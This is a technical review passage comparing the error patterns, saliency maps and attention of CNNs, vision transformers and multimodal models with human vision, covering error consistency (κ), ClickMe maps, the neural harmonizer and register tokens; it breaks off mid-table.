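A κ of 1 means the two observers fail on exactly the same images, 0 means they share as many errors as chance would produce, and negative values mean they share fewer.

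Suppose two observers each get 75 of 100 images right. By chance, they would both be right on about 56 images and both wrong on about six, so the expected agreement, c_exp, is 0.625. If they agree on 70 images, with 60 right for both and ten wrong for both, their error consistency is κ = (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.20.

Now suppose one observer gets 95 right and the other 60. Even if the better observer's five errors all fall among the other's 40, only one of them is right on the remaining 35 images, so the overlap can't exceed 0.65. The expected overlap is 0.57 + 0.02 = 0.59, so κ is at most 0.06/0.41, or about 0.15. In general, c_obs can't exceed 1 − |p₁ − p₂|. So a low κ may mean that two observers fail on different images, or only that one of them fails much more often.

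κ is uninformative at extreme accuracies. If only one observer makes errors, κ is 0 no matter which images that observer gets wrong. If neither makes any, κ is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

### κ as a copying probability

A κ of 0.20 is hard to picture. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a more intuitive reading for observers who are equally accurate. Imagine that the second observer copies the first one's result, right or wrong, with probability p_copy and otherwise answers independently. The two agree on every copied image and on a share c_exp of the others:

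c_obs = p_copy + (1 − p_copy) c_exp

Subtracting c_exp leaves p_copy(1 − c_exp), and dividing by 1 − c_exp leaves p_copy, so κ is the copying probability. In the example of two observers with 75% accuracy, the second copies 20 of 100 results and agrees by chance on 50 of the remaining 80, which gives the overlap of 70. The copying is hypothetical, but "as if the network copied one answer in five" is easier to judge than a κ of 0.20.

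When accuracies differ, κ is the copying probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the mismatch. With p₁ as the accuracy of the observer whose results the other copies, the factor is:

f = 2p₁(1 − p₁) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose a person is right on 95% of images and a network on 60%. The network could copy at most 63% of the person's results, because copying more would push its accuracy above 60%. At these accuracies, κ is 0.23 times the share copied, so even copying 63% gives a κ of only 0.15.

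If the person is right on exactly half of the images, f equals 1 and κ equals the copying probability, whatever the network's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend using images that people get right about half the time when comparing networks of different accuracy. Otherwise a network can get a lower κ simply because it is more accurate than people.

### Sixteen CNNs and ten people

Geirhos and colleagues compared the answers ten people had given to cue-conflict images, edge drawings and silhouettes with those of 16 CNNs trained on ImageNet. On cue-conflict images, where the shape counted as the correct answer, pairs of people had an average error consistency (κ) of 0.331, while ResNet-50 and people had only 0.068. AlexNet, from 2012, was slightly higher at 0.080, and CORnet-S, a recurrent network modelled on the brain, scored 0.066.

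Pairs of CNNs agreed more than pairs of people did on all three kinds of image. The highest κ, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 on edge drawings, even though the two have very different depths and different connections between layers. CNNs from the same family agreed somewhat more than CNNs from different families, but agreement was high in both cases. Geirhos and colleagues point out that this makes voting among several CNNs less useful, since voting helps most when the CNNs make different mistakes. Shared mistakes are also a safety concern when one AI system is supposed to catch another's errors.

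They concluded that people and CNNs very likely use different strategies. The accuracies in the same paper make this conclusion less certain. The table gives the average accuracies of people and ResNet-50, and the highest κ possible for two observers with those accuracies.

| Images | People's accuracy | ResNet-50's accuracy | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict | 78% | 18% | 0.12 |
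| Edge drawings | 87% | 14% | 0.05 |
| Silhouettes | 75% | 54% | 0.55 |

On cue-conflict images, ResNet-50's error consistency with humans (κ) was 0.068, more than half the maximum its accuracy allowed. Humans' consistency with each other was 0.331. Most of the gap reflects how rarely ResNet-50 answers with the shape, which the shape bias score already showed. On edge drawings, κ was almost certain to be near zero.

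The comparisons between CNNs don't have this problem. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 had accuracies of 24% and 20% on the edge drawings, so a high κ was possible but not guaranteed. The evidence that CNNs fail on the same images as each other is therefore stronger than the evidence that they fail on different images from people.

The errors of CNNs with higher ImageNet accuracy were more human-like only on silhouettes, the fairest of the three tests. On cue-conflict images and edge drawings, accuracy was unrelated to how human-like the errors were. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the more accurate CNNs' errors were less human-like, though this comparison used only two people, and everyone was right about 96% of the time.

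Training on stylised images also raised κ. On cue-conflict images, a CNN with a shape bias of 81% had a κ of 0.195 with people, nearly three times that of the ordinary ResNet-50. Some of this increase is a mathematical effect of higher accuracy, because a network that answers by shape more often is also right more often, which raises the maximum possible κ.

### Which wrong answer a network gives

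A person who misclassifies a car will probably call it a truck, and a network that calls it a dog has made a different kind of error. Since κ does not distinguish between these errors, Tuli and colleagues added two measures based on the confusion matrix, a table that counts how often an observer gives each answer for each true class.

With 16 classes, the matrix has 256 cells, of which 240 are errors. For the class-wise measure, Tuli and colleagues added up the errors for each true class, which shows whether an observer fails mostly on bears, say, or on bottles. For the inter-class measure, they kept all 240 cells, which also show what the observer said instead. In both cases they divided the counts by the total number of errors to get a distribution, p for a network and q for people, and measured how far apart the two were:

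JS(p, q) = √( [D(p‖m) + D(q‖m)] / 2 ), with D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here m is the average of the two distributions. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical, and a smaller distance means more human-like errors.

One study tested four ViTs and a ResNet-50 on cue-conflict images. All five were trained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet, so both architectures had the same training data. The ViTs had higher error consistency (κ) with people and a smaller class-wise distance, meaning that their errors fell more often on the classes people also find hard. The ResNet was closer to people on the inter-class measure, meaning that its wrong labels were more like the ones people chose.

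This reversal might come partly from the images. Every shape appears with every texture equally often, so a network that always named the texture would spread its errors evenly over all 240 cells. An even spread can be closer to the human distribution than errors concentrated in the wrong cells, even if the network has no human-like sense of which objects look alike. Still, the result is a good reason not to call one architecture "more human-like" based on κ alone. Across the models Tuli and colleagues examined, κ closely tracked the class-wise distance but had no correlation with the inter-class distance.

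They then fine-tuned the ResNet and the smallest ViT on augmented ImageNet pictures. Shape bias rose in both, but the ResNet's κ with people fell significantly and its inter-class distance grew. The ViT's error consistency did not change significantly. A higher shape bias therefore doesn't guarantee more human-like errors, at least for the ResNet. The two networks had separate fine-tuning settings, so it isn't clear that convolution caused the drop in the ResNet's κ.

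### Fifty-two models on seventeen sets of images

Geirhos and a larger group then ran a much bigger comparison, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, in which 90 people gave 85,120 answers to images from 17 datasets. Five of the datasets each use one kind of altered image: sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images or stylised pictures. The other twelve mostly distort photographs to varying degrees, for example by adding noise or reducing contrast. The exposure time and the 16 categories were the same as in the cue-conflict experiment.

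The 52 models included 24 standard CNNs, five plain ViTs, eight self-supervised networks and several models trained on very large datasets. For each model, the group computed κ with every person under every condition and averaged the results. The table shows where some of the models ranked.

| Rank by κ with people | Model | Design | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CLIP ViT-B | ViT | 400 million images with captions |
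| 2, 3, 4, 8, 9 and 22 | BiT-M (six ResNets) | CNN | 14 million images |
| 5, 6 and 10 | ResNet-50, stronger adversarial training | CNN | ImageNet |
| 11, 12 and 13 | ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-S | ViT | ImageNet |
| 17 and 20 | ViT-B and ViT-L | ViT | 14 million images |
| 18 | ResNet-50, standard | CNN | ImageNet |
| 45 | Noisy Student | CNN | 300 million images |
| 50, 51 and 52 | ResNet-50, early self-supervised methods | CNN | ImageNet |

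Neither architecture has a consistent advantage in this ranking. The top-ranked model is a ViT, but five of the six BiT-M networks, which are CNNs, rank above every plain ViT. The CNNs mostly ranked higher when both architectures were trained on 14 million images, but the ViTs ranked just above the best standard CNNs when both were trained on ImageNet alone.

The smallest BiT-M network is the same ResNet that had a lower κ than the ViTs in Tuli and colleagues' test. That test used only cue-conflict images, on which a network is right only if it answers by shape. Here, with results averaged over 17 kinds of image, the order is different and the ResNet ranks fourth.

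Training mattered far more than the choice between the two designs. Variants of ResNet-50 ranked fourth and also took the last three places. High accuracy did not ensure human-like errors either. Noisy Student was the most accurate model on these datasets, and more accurate than people, but only seven models had a lower κ.

On five of the seventeen datasets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images), people were more accurate than the models, and a model's accuracy predicted its κ with people almost perfectly. On the other twelve, where models now beat people, greater accuracy did not improve κ. *Partial success* treats the five as promising and the twelve as disappointing. Part of the contrast could again be arithmetic, because the limit on κ rises as a model's accuracy approaches people's and falls as the model moves further ahead of them.

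On sketches, most models made highly similar errors and formed one large cluster that included CNNs, ViTs, self-supervised networks and adversarially trained networks. A few models trained on much more data fell between this cluster and people, including CLIP and two standard CNNs trained on 940 million images. Some of these models agreed more with people than with ordinary networks.

The group's explanation is that networks trained on similar photographs learn the same shortcuts, whatever their architecture. If so, copies of one network trained on very different datasets should agree less than two different networks trained on the same dataset. A ResNet-50 should also agree more with a ViT than with a BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches, even though BagNet is a CNN, because the ViT is flexible enough to use the same shortcuts and the BagNet is not. The group reports evidence for both predictions,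 which suggests that architecture matters mainly when it prevents a network from using the features that its training favours.

CLIP's first place is harder to explain, because it differs from a standard CNN in its data, objective and architecture. To test whether better labels were the reason, the group used CLIP to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet images and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels. It recognised altered images no better than one trained on the original labels. A ResNet-50 trained the way CLIP was did surprisingly badly on altered images, which the group interprets as an interaction between CLIP's objective and the ViT. These experiments measured accuracy rather than κ, so they don't establish that the same combination produced CLIP's human-like errors.

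### How reliable the ranking is

Neither study put confidence intervals around the scores of individual models in this ranking, and κ is a noisy statistic. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of observers with a true κ of 0.5 and found that even with 400 images, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the 52-model study. Estimates also tend to be too low when there are few images and accuracies are close to 100%, because in some samples one observer makes no errors, which makes κ 0.

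To estimate the uncertainty in the actual ranking, they resampled the recorded answers with replacement 10,000 times and repeated the entire calculation each time. Each model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours, but the broad order was fairly stable. The average rank correlation with the original (Kendall's τ) was 0.88, meaning about 94% of the pairs of models kept their order. People also still agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them.

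The same problem affects Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain and bases part of its behavioural score on these human answers. CLIP's ViT came first again, but any of the top ten models could have been second. Klein and colleagues had to reconstruct these intervals from published scores and assumed accuracies because nobody had stored the models' individual answers.

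Given the reanalysis, small differences between architectures in this ranking are meaningless. It still doesn't support the idea that ViTs make more human-like errors, because the plain ViTs weren't ahead to begin with. The very large spread among ResNet-50s is much harder to dismiss as noise.

The gap between human-human and human-model consistency may also be somewhat inflated. A large difference in accuracy limits how high κ can be, and such differences are common between a person and a model, while two people usually have similar accuracies. Klein and colleagues considered excluding the worst mismatches but kept them, because each model would otherwise be tested on a different set of images and the scores would not be comparable.

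For future experiments, they recommend at least 1,000 images per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, and never more than 90%. κ is simplest to interpret at 50% accuracy, but they suggest a higher level partly because people lose motivation when they get too many answers wrong.

### Distortions that web-trained models haven't seen

Collections of web images already contain plenty of blur and noise, so these distortions no longer test whether a model can handle something new. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six stranger distortions. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other small pictures, another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with stickers. Nineteen people gave 11,400 answers in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each image.

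The best of the 58 models matched or beat the best person on most of these distortions. They were far ahead on stickers, overlaid geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares, while people still beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. But κ between people and models was only 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models on older images. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models became more accurate without becoming more human-like, and probably use cues that people don't, including parts of the background.

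That is a reasonable explanation, but the scores alone don't prove it. A model that is far more accurate than people on the sticker images can't have a high κ with them on those images, even if people also miss every image it misses. The study collected 600 answers per person, fewer than the 1,000 recommended by Klein, who worked on both papers. Klein and colleagues also list it among the studies that reported κ without confidence intervals. Its results are better evidence that accuracy and human-like errors don't always go together than that any particular design causes this.

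### Silhouettes again, with newer models

By 2026, the silhouettes from the early CNN experiments had become fairly easy for most models. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 of them as part of a set of visual grouping tasks. Fifteen of the models were image encoders, and the other 30 were larger systems that take in a picture and answer in text. Seven of the larger systems have public weights, and 23 are closed, so outsiders can use them but can't inspect them.

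They compared each model's results with the share of ten people who had recognised each silhouette. The numerator of κ can then be written as a covariance, where m is 1 if the model is right about an image and 0 if it is wrong, and p is the share of people who are right about it:

κ = 2 Cov(m, p) / (1 − c_exp)

In this form, κ measures whether a model tends to fail on the images that more people find hard. The average κ between two people was 0.489, which Athreya and Malladi use as the human ceiling, though individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812.

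People recognised 71.9% of the silhouettes. Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate, but only four of those reached the κ ceiling: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-Pro and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude-Opus-4.6, which had the highest κ at 0.589. The other 30 had a median κ of 78% of the ceiling, although their accuracy allowed a higher one. SigLIP, for example, was right on 83.8% of the images, which allows a κ of up to about 0.66 with a person of average accuracy, but its κ was 0.365.

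The image encoders are more informative about architecture, because their designs are public.

| Encoder | Design | Training | Accuracy (%) | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN | Labels | 73.8 | 0.315 |
| ConvNeXt-S | CNN | Labels | 80.0 | 0.373 |
| ViT-B/16 | ViT | Labels | 76.2 | 0.218 |
| DeiT-T | ViT | Labels | 71.3 | 0.223 |
| Swin-T | ViT with windowed attention | Labels | 80.0 | 0.373 |
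| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | Neither | Labels | 61.3 | 0.199 |
| MAE-B | ViT | Predicting hidden patches | 38.8 | 0.188 |
| DINOv2-B | ViT | Self-supervised | 80.0 | 0.441 |
| SigLIP-B/16 | ViT | Captions | 83.8 | 0.365 |
| CLIP-B/32 | ViT | Captions | 75.0 | 0.453 |

Among the label-trained encoders, both CNNs scored higher than both plain ViTs. Swin-T, which uses windowed attention, had the same accuracy and κ as ConvNeXt-S. These results may suggest that some built-in locality helps, but with only 80 images the intervals are wide, and a difference such as 0.218 against 0.315 could easily be noise.

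The ViTs share an architecture, but their scores range from 0.188 to 0.453 depending on how they were trained. Athreya and Malladi conclude that the training objective, rather than the class of model, determines how human-like the grouping is. Their results support this only partly, because the encoders trained with different objectives also used different datasets. Training on captions did not guarantee a high score either. EVA02-CLIP, another caption-trained encoder, scored 0.216, while a version of EVA02 trained to fill in hidden parts of images scored 0.368.

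These figures also depend on how Athreya and Malladi got an answer from each encoder. They built a prototype of each class from the other half of the silhouettes and chose the class with the nearest prototype. A network's own classifier might fail on different images.

### Why closed models can't settle the question

The four models that reached the human ceiling show that a machine's errors on silhouettes can match a person's about as well as another person's do. They don't show which architecture makes this possible, because their developers haven't disclosed whether the part that processes the image is a plain ViT, a hybrid or something else, how large it is, or what images and objectives were used to train it. The answers also pass through a large language model, which may correct the vision system's errors or add its own.

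Comparing successive versions of a model does little to isolate the effect of architecture. Claude-Opus-4.6 scored 0.589, while its successor, Claude-Opus-4.7, scored 0.329 despite being slightly more accurate. The drop could be due to a change in architecture, data or later training, or largely to the small number of images. The silhouettes have also been public for years, so some of these models may have seen them during training.

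A closed model can show that machines can do better than previously known, but its score isn't evidence for or against convolution or attention. Researchers can't look up its design and training data, or retrain it with one thing changed, as they can with an open model.

### Errors on questions about images

All of these experiments asked for the name of an object. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead used other questions about images, such as where one object is in relation to another. In the main experiments, 120 people each saw part of a set of 960 images with questions and chose between two answers. They saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and the question came either before or after the image.

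The viewing conditions strongly affected how much people agreed. The κ between one person and the majority of the others was 0.37 when people glimpsed the image and learned the question afterwards, and 0.63 when they knew the question and could take their time. The human ceiling therefore depends on the experiment as well as on the people, and the 200-millisecond exposures in the earlier studies may have lowered it compared with free viewing.

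The best κ between any of the 20 models and people was about 0.4, well below 0.63. The number isn't directly comparable with those for 16 categories, because with only two options a guess is right half the time, and lucky guesses make errors look more random.

Kang and colleagues compared dual encoders with autoregressive models, not CNNs with ViTs. The six dual encoders process the image and the text separately, as CLIP does. The 14 autoregressive models pass the encoded image and the question to a language model. The dual encoders' errors most resembled those of people who had only glimpsed the image, while the autoregressive models' errors mostly resembled those of people who had looked for as long as they wanted.

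Differences in accuracy could explain much of this. Every dual encoder was less accurate than every autoregressive model, and a less accurate model will tend to resemble people under harder conditions. Kang and colleagues formed 16 pairs with one model of each kind and removed questions until the two were equally accurate. In only six of the pairs, the autoregressive model still resembled people who knew the question and took their time. On average, the difference between the designs shrank but kept the same direction. The designs also differed in training data, objective and size.

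One comparison tested two systems that use the same image encoder, CLIP's ViT-L/14. CLIP, which chose answers by matching images to text, made errors most like those of people who had glimpsed the image. LLaVA-1.5-13B, which passes the encoder's patch tokens to a language model, made errors most like those of people who knew the question and could look freely. Systems with the same image encoder can therefore differ considerably in their patterns of errors, though this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language model because the two systems also differ in training and scale.

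## Do models use the same parts of the image as people?

A network and a person can give the same answer, and even fail on the same photographs, while relying on different parts of the image. BagNet, for instance, often recognised a tench, a kind of fish, by the fingers holding it. To compare the two, researchers need one map of the parts the network relied on and another of the parts people relied on. The network's map depends on the method used to compute it, and the human map depends on the task people were given.

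### Finding the evidence in a network

Gradient saliency measures how much the score for a class would change if a pixel changed very slightly. If F_c(x) is the network's score for class c on image x, the map is the size of the derivative at each pixel:

M(x) = |∂F_c(x) / ∂x|

One backward pass through the network gives the value for every pixel, but these values describe only the effect of tiny changes. If an image contains so much evidence for "dog" that the network's score has levelled off, the dog's face can get a low value even though the network used it.

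Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a late layer instead of on pixels. It gives each map Aᵏ a weight, which is the gradient of the class score averaged over the map's Z positions. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂F_c/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, M = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The result is coarse, often a grid of 7 × 7 cells stretched over the photograph.

In a ViT, one can also look at the attention weights themselves, usually those that the class token gives to each patch. Attention rollout combines them across layers. With A_L for the attention matrix of layer L, averaged over heads, and I for the identity matrix, which represents the connection that carries each token past the attention step unchanged:

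R_L = ½(A_L + I) R_{L−1}, with R₀ = I

The map is the class token's row in the last R. Suppose the class token gives one patch a weight of 0.4 in the second layer, and that patch gives a neighbour a weight of 0.5 in the first layer. The route through that patch then adds ½ × 0.4 × ½ × 0.5 = 0.05 to the neighbour's total.

Occlusion covers a region U with grey or some other filler, runs the network again and records the drop in the score:

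drop(U) = F_c(x) − F_c(x with U covered)

Sliding the cover across the image produces a map. This is the most direct of the four methods, but a grey square is itself an unfamiliar object, and covering one wheel of a car changes little if the other is enough to identify it. The method is also slow, taking an average of 11 seconds per image in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), compared with about 0.03 seconds for gradient saliency.

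An attention map doesn't by itself show which parts of an image caused the model's answer. A weight shows how much of a token enters a sum, but the token's value may be close to zero, or later layers may not use it. By the middle of the network, each token also carries information from other patches, so a high weight on a patch of sky doesn't mean that the sky affected the answer. The weights are also the same whichever class is being explained. Blocking attention and checking whether the answer changes, as in the experiments with visual anagrams, gives better evidence.

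Some of these methods fit only one architecture. A CNN has no attention weights, so rollout can't run on it. Of the eight networks that Nishankar and colleagues tested, only the plain ViT-B/16 had the class token that rollout needs. Grad-CAM was designed for CNNs, which compute the class score from their last feature maps. A plain ViT computes the class score from the class token, so its final patch tokens receive no gradient, and Nishankar and colleagues had to take its map from an earlier point in the last block. A study that uses Grad-CAM for its CNN and an attention-based method for its ViT therefore compares two methods as well as two architectures.

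### Finding the evidence in people

The largest collection of human importance maps comes from ClickMe, a game that Drew Linsley and three co-workers introduced in 2019. A player marks the parts of a photograph that seem important for recognising the object. The marked parts appear on a blank canvas, and a partner tries to name the object as quickly as possible. A pixel's importance is the probability that players clicked it. ClickMe covers 196,499 ImageNet photographs. An earlier version, Clicktionary, covers only 200, but its maps are more reliable.

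These maps show what people believe is useful, which may differ from what their own vision relies on. In Clicktionary the partner was another person, but in ClickMe it was VGG16, a CNN. Players may have learned to reveal whatever VGG16 could recognise, which would bias the maps slightly towards the features CNNs use.

Partial-image tests measure what part of an image is enough for recognition. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) took the 200 Clicktionary photographs and revealed between 1% and 100% of the important pixels, starting from the most important one, against a scrambled background. They showed 199 people the pictures for 400 milliseconds each and gave them another 150 milliseconds to decide whether the picture contained an animal. The result is a curve of accuracy against the share of pixels revealed,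 which can also be drawn for a network.

Eye tracking records where people look, which is only a loose guide to which parts of an image they use. People take in a good deal from the edge of their vision, and they look near the middle of almost any picture. Sirotkina (2026), in *Human versus Computer Vision*, tested how much this preference for the middle matters with 2,993 American adults who viewed news images at home while a webcam recorded their gaze. Each map of predicted gaze was scored by the probability that it gives a higher value to a place where someone looked than to a randomly chosen place, so 0.5 is chance. A fixed blob in the centre of the frame scored 0.715, more than any of six models that predict gaze from the image (0.549 to 0.692). A map made from other viewers' gaze scored 0.735. When Sirotkina took the comparison places from gaze on other images, which removes the benefit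 of simply predicting the centre, the blob fell to 0.502, the best model scored 0.543 and other viewers' gaze scored 0.547. So a network can appear to agree with human gaze merely because its map is strongest in the middle.

### The overlap score and what it found

Fel and colleagues compared 84 networks with the ClickMe maps. Fifty were CNNs trained on ImageNet alone, and ten were in a group labelled vision transformers. The rest included CNNs trained on extra data, self-supervised networks, and networks trained to resist noise or adversarial changes. They used gradient saliency for every network, so at least the method was the same across architectures.

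For each photograph, they ranked the pixels by importance in the network's map and in the human map, and computed Spearman's rank correlation ρ between the two. They then divided by the human ceiling:

agreement = average ρ(network, people) / 0.66

The ceiling is 0.66, the average correlation between the maps of two random halves of the participants over 1,000 splits. A network could in principle exceed this ceiling and score above 100%, because the average map of all participants is less noisy than that of half of them.

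The best network, a CNN called DenseNet121, reached only 38%, which corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.25. People mostly chose parts of objects, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, while the networks relied more on the surroundings. Fel and colleagues also scored a single average ClickMe map, which is strongest near the centre and the same for every photograph. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than this map.

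Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement with people fell as ImageNet accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8%, scored 22% on agreement, about the same as BagNet-33, whose accuracy is only 63%. The decline also appeared with the Clicktionary maps and in the partial-image test. It remained when Fel and colleagues shrank the ClickMe maps by factors of 4 and 16, so fine detail alone doesn't explain it. They suggest that part of newer networks' accuracy may come from shortcuts in ImageNet.

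The study gives little sign of a difference between CNNs and ViTs. The ViT that Fel and colleagues later retrained originally scored 28.7%, between the scores of two CNNs, ConvNeXt and DenseNet121. They also used weights released by each network's developers, so the networks differed in training as well as design.

In the partial-image test, BagNet-33 came closest to the human curve, although it can't use the arrangement of an object's parts. A network can evidently produce a similar curve without combining the evidence in a similar way. Networks that matched the ClickMe maps tended to match the human curve too, but the correlation was moderate (0.51), and for Clicktionary it was 0.21 and not significant. This suggests that choosing the same regions as people is at least partly separate from using them in the same way.

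The main follow-up, by some of the same researchers, is *Can deep neural networks learn biological vision?* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025). It analysed hundreds of CNNs, ViTs and hybrids and found the same reversal, along with a similar one for brain recordings. Training data and training routine were related to agreement with the ClickMe maps among the less accurate networks, but not among the more accurate ones. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 agreed most with the human maps, capturing about half of their variance.

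The winning network in that last result may rely on more human-like regions, or it may just have cleaner gradients. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to tiny changes in pixels, and gradients measure that sensitivity. An occlusion map of the same network would help to decide between these explanations, since it doesn't use gradients.

*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also follows Fel and colleagues' procedure but varies the training objective. Even gradient saliency does not suit every design equally well, and the procedure had to change here because the classifier sits on top of a pretrained network that compresses the image. Gradients through that network would have dominated an ordinary saliency map.

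### Training networks on the human maps

Fel and colleagues then added the human maps to the training objective, a method they call the neural harmonizer. Let g be the network's saliency map and φ the human map:

L = λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖ + L_labels + λ₂ Σ θ²

Pᵢ produces smaller, blurrier copies of a map, so the network doesn't have to match people's clicks pixel by pixel. The function z rescales each copy to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the plus sign keeps only the above-average values, which restricts the comparison to the regions that matter most. L_labels is the usual penalty for wrong labels, and the last term discourages large weights.

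The ViT's agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4%. Harmonised versions of VGG16 and ResNet-50 improved in much the same way. EfficientNetB0, another CNN, agreed with people much more than before but gained hardly any accuracy. Fel and colleagues saw the greatest benefit in the ViT and suspect that the method suits networks with a weak inductive bias. That is a guess, because they tested only one ViT and three CNNs, but the experiment shows that neither architecture prevents a network from producing human-like saliency maps.

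It is less clear how far the networks' strategy changed, because the harmonizer trains a network to improve its gradient maps and the score is also based on gradient maps, though for other photographs. The harmonised ViT also became more like people on the partial-image test, which is a more independent check. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because Fel and colleagues confirmed that their training recipe without the harmonizer reproduced the published accuracy of ResNet-50 and VGG16 but don't report the same check for the ViT.

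Attention rollout gave very different results for the same two ViTs. Its correlation with the ClickMe maps was 0.393 for the ordinary ViT and 0.38 for the harmonised one. Fel and colleagues infer that the harmonizer changed how the ViT turns visual information into a decision, but not where it attends. This illustrates why attention can't be used to show which parts of the image a decision depends on. If 0.393 is a raw correlation, as it appears to be, dividing it by 0.66 gives the ordinary ViT about 60%, twice its gradient score and well above DenseNet121. Switching from gradients to attention rollout could therefore move the ViT from the middle of the table to the top without any change to the network.

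### Attention and human gaze

Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025), in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, asked whether the training objective affects where a ViT attends. They trained 36 small ViTs on the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, 18 with labels and 18 with DINO, the self-supervised method that preceded DINOv2. Each group of 18 had six networks with 4 layers, six with 8 and six with 12.

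The human data came from 104 people who watched a 77-second video of short scenes with human characters. Yamamoto and colleagues showed the video to each ViT frame by frame and treated the peak of each head's attention map as that head's gaze. They computed the typical distance between each pair of gaze paths, then measured how far each head was from the centre of the human group.

The DINO networks were much closer to people than the label-trained ones at every depth. For the 12-layer DINO networks, the distance did not differ significantly from that of typically developing adults (p = 0.10). In the middle-to-late layers of the deeper DINO networks, the heads fell into three groups, with 24 of 144 attending to faces, 92 to whole figures and 28 to the background. Only the face group was much like human gaze, though its heads attended to faces 92% of the time, compared with 65% for adults.

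In a second set of 200 clips, the match held for drama but was weaker for cartoons and weaker still for nature films. A simple hand-built model based on colour, contrast and motion did better on nature films than elsewhere. In a clip of two boys talking, adults' gaze switched between them, while the face heads mostly stayed on the boy whose face was larger. The ViTs processed one frame at a time, so they couldn't use the motion that probably guided people.

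Yamamoto and colleagues compared only the heads closest to people, either the best one or the best five in each network. A 12-layer network has 72 heads and a 4-layer one has 24, so part of the improvement with depth could come from having more candidates. That can't explain the gap between networks trained with DINO and those trained with labels, because networks of the same depth have the same number of heads. But the DINO and label-trained networks also used different training recipes, including different ways of cropping the photographs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the recipe.

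*Teaching Matters*, an earlier comparison of differently trained ViTs from 2022, found something similar without eye tracking. It measured how well the best attention head in each layer overlaps with the outline of the object. In the late layers, the overlap was much worse for label-trained ViTs and CLIP than for self-supervised ViTs, but the difference was smaller in the early and middle layers. Three other self-supervised methods did about as well as DINO, so the result doesn't depend on DINO's particular objective.

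Architecture can matter here too. *Efficient Self-supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning* (2021) kept DINO's training but replaced the plain ViT with a transformer that shrinks its feature maps in stages, as a CNN does. With this change, the attention maps no longer picked out the main object. The comparison covers only two kinds of transformer, and there is no equivalent measurement for a CNN because it has no attention maps.

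Human-like gaze may not be the best way to choose which parts of an image a classifier sees. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) selected these parts using either DINO's attention or a model trained on human gaze. DINO's attention worked better overall, but it also used more of the image.

### Tokens that distort attention maps

Many large ViTs attend strongly to a few patches of empty background. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced this to tokens whose output values are about ten times as large as those of other tokens. These large-valued tokens made up 2.37% of the tokens in the largest DINOv2 model. They emerged around layer 15 of 40 and only after a third of the training. Of the six model sizes, only the three largest had them.

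These tokens occur in patches that closely resemble their neighbours, such as plain sky, where the network loses little by discarding the local content. Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the tokens to test what they contain. The classifiers could identify a normal token's position 41.7% of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8% of the time. Outlier tokens were far better for classifying the whole image. On a dataset of car models, classification from a single outlier token was 85.2% accurate, compared with 10.8% from a normal token. The network apparently reuses these tokens to store information about the entire image.

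A bright spot on the sky in such a map therefore doesn't mean that the network used the sky as evidence. To remove the outliers, Darcet and colleagues added a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. In networks trained with registers, the patches no longer had outliers and the maps were smooth. The ImageNet accuracy of a label-trained ViT stayed at 84.7%, though its attention maps looked very different. Registers improved the score of a method that finds objects from the network's internal features from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 on one dataset, but made it slightly worse with a caption-trained ViT.

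The problem affects all three common kinds of training. Darcet and colleagues found outliers in ViTs trained with labels, with captions and with DINOv2, but not in the original DINO. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) found artefacts in the same three kinds of model. It may be possible to remove them without retraining. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) edits the activity of the neurons that create them. Any study that compares ViTs' attention with human gaze should check for outlier tokens first, because a single one can become the peak of the map. Yamamoto and colleagues' networks are smaller than the sizes at which DINOv2 developed outliers, but label-trained ViTs can develop them at smaller sizes.

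### Changing the method and the training

Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark shows how much comparisons between architectures depend on the method. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs with exact object outlines and measured the share of each saliency map inside the outline. A random map would score 0.18. One method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image.

| Method | ResNet-50 (CNN) | ViT-B/16 (ViT) | MaxViT-S (local and grid attention) | MobileViT (hybrid) | EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) |
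|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
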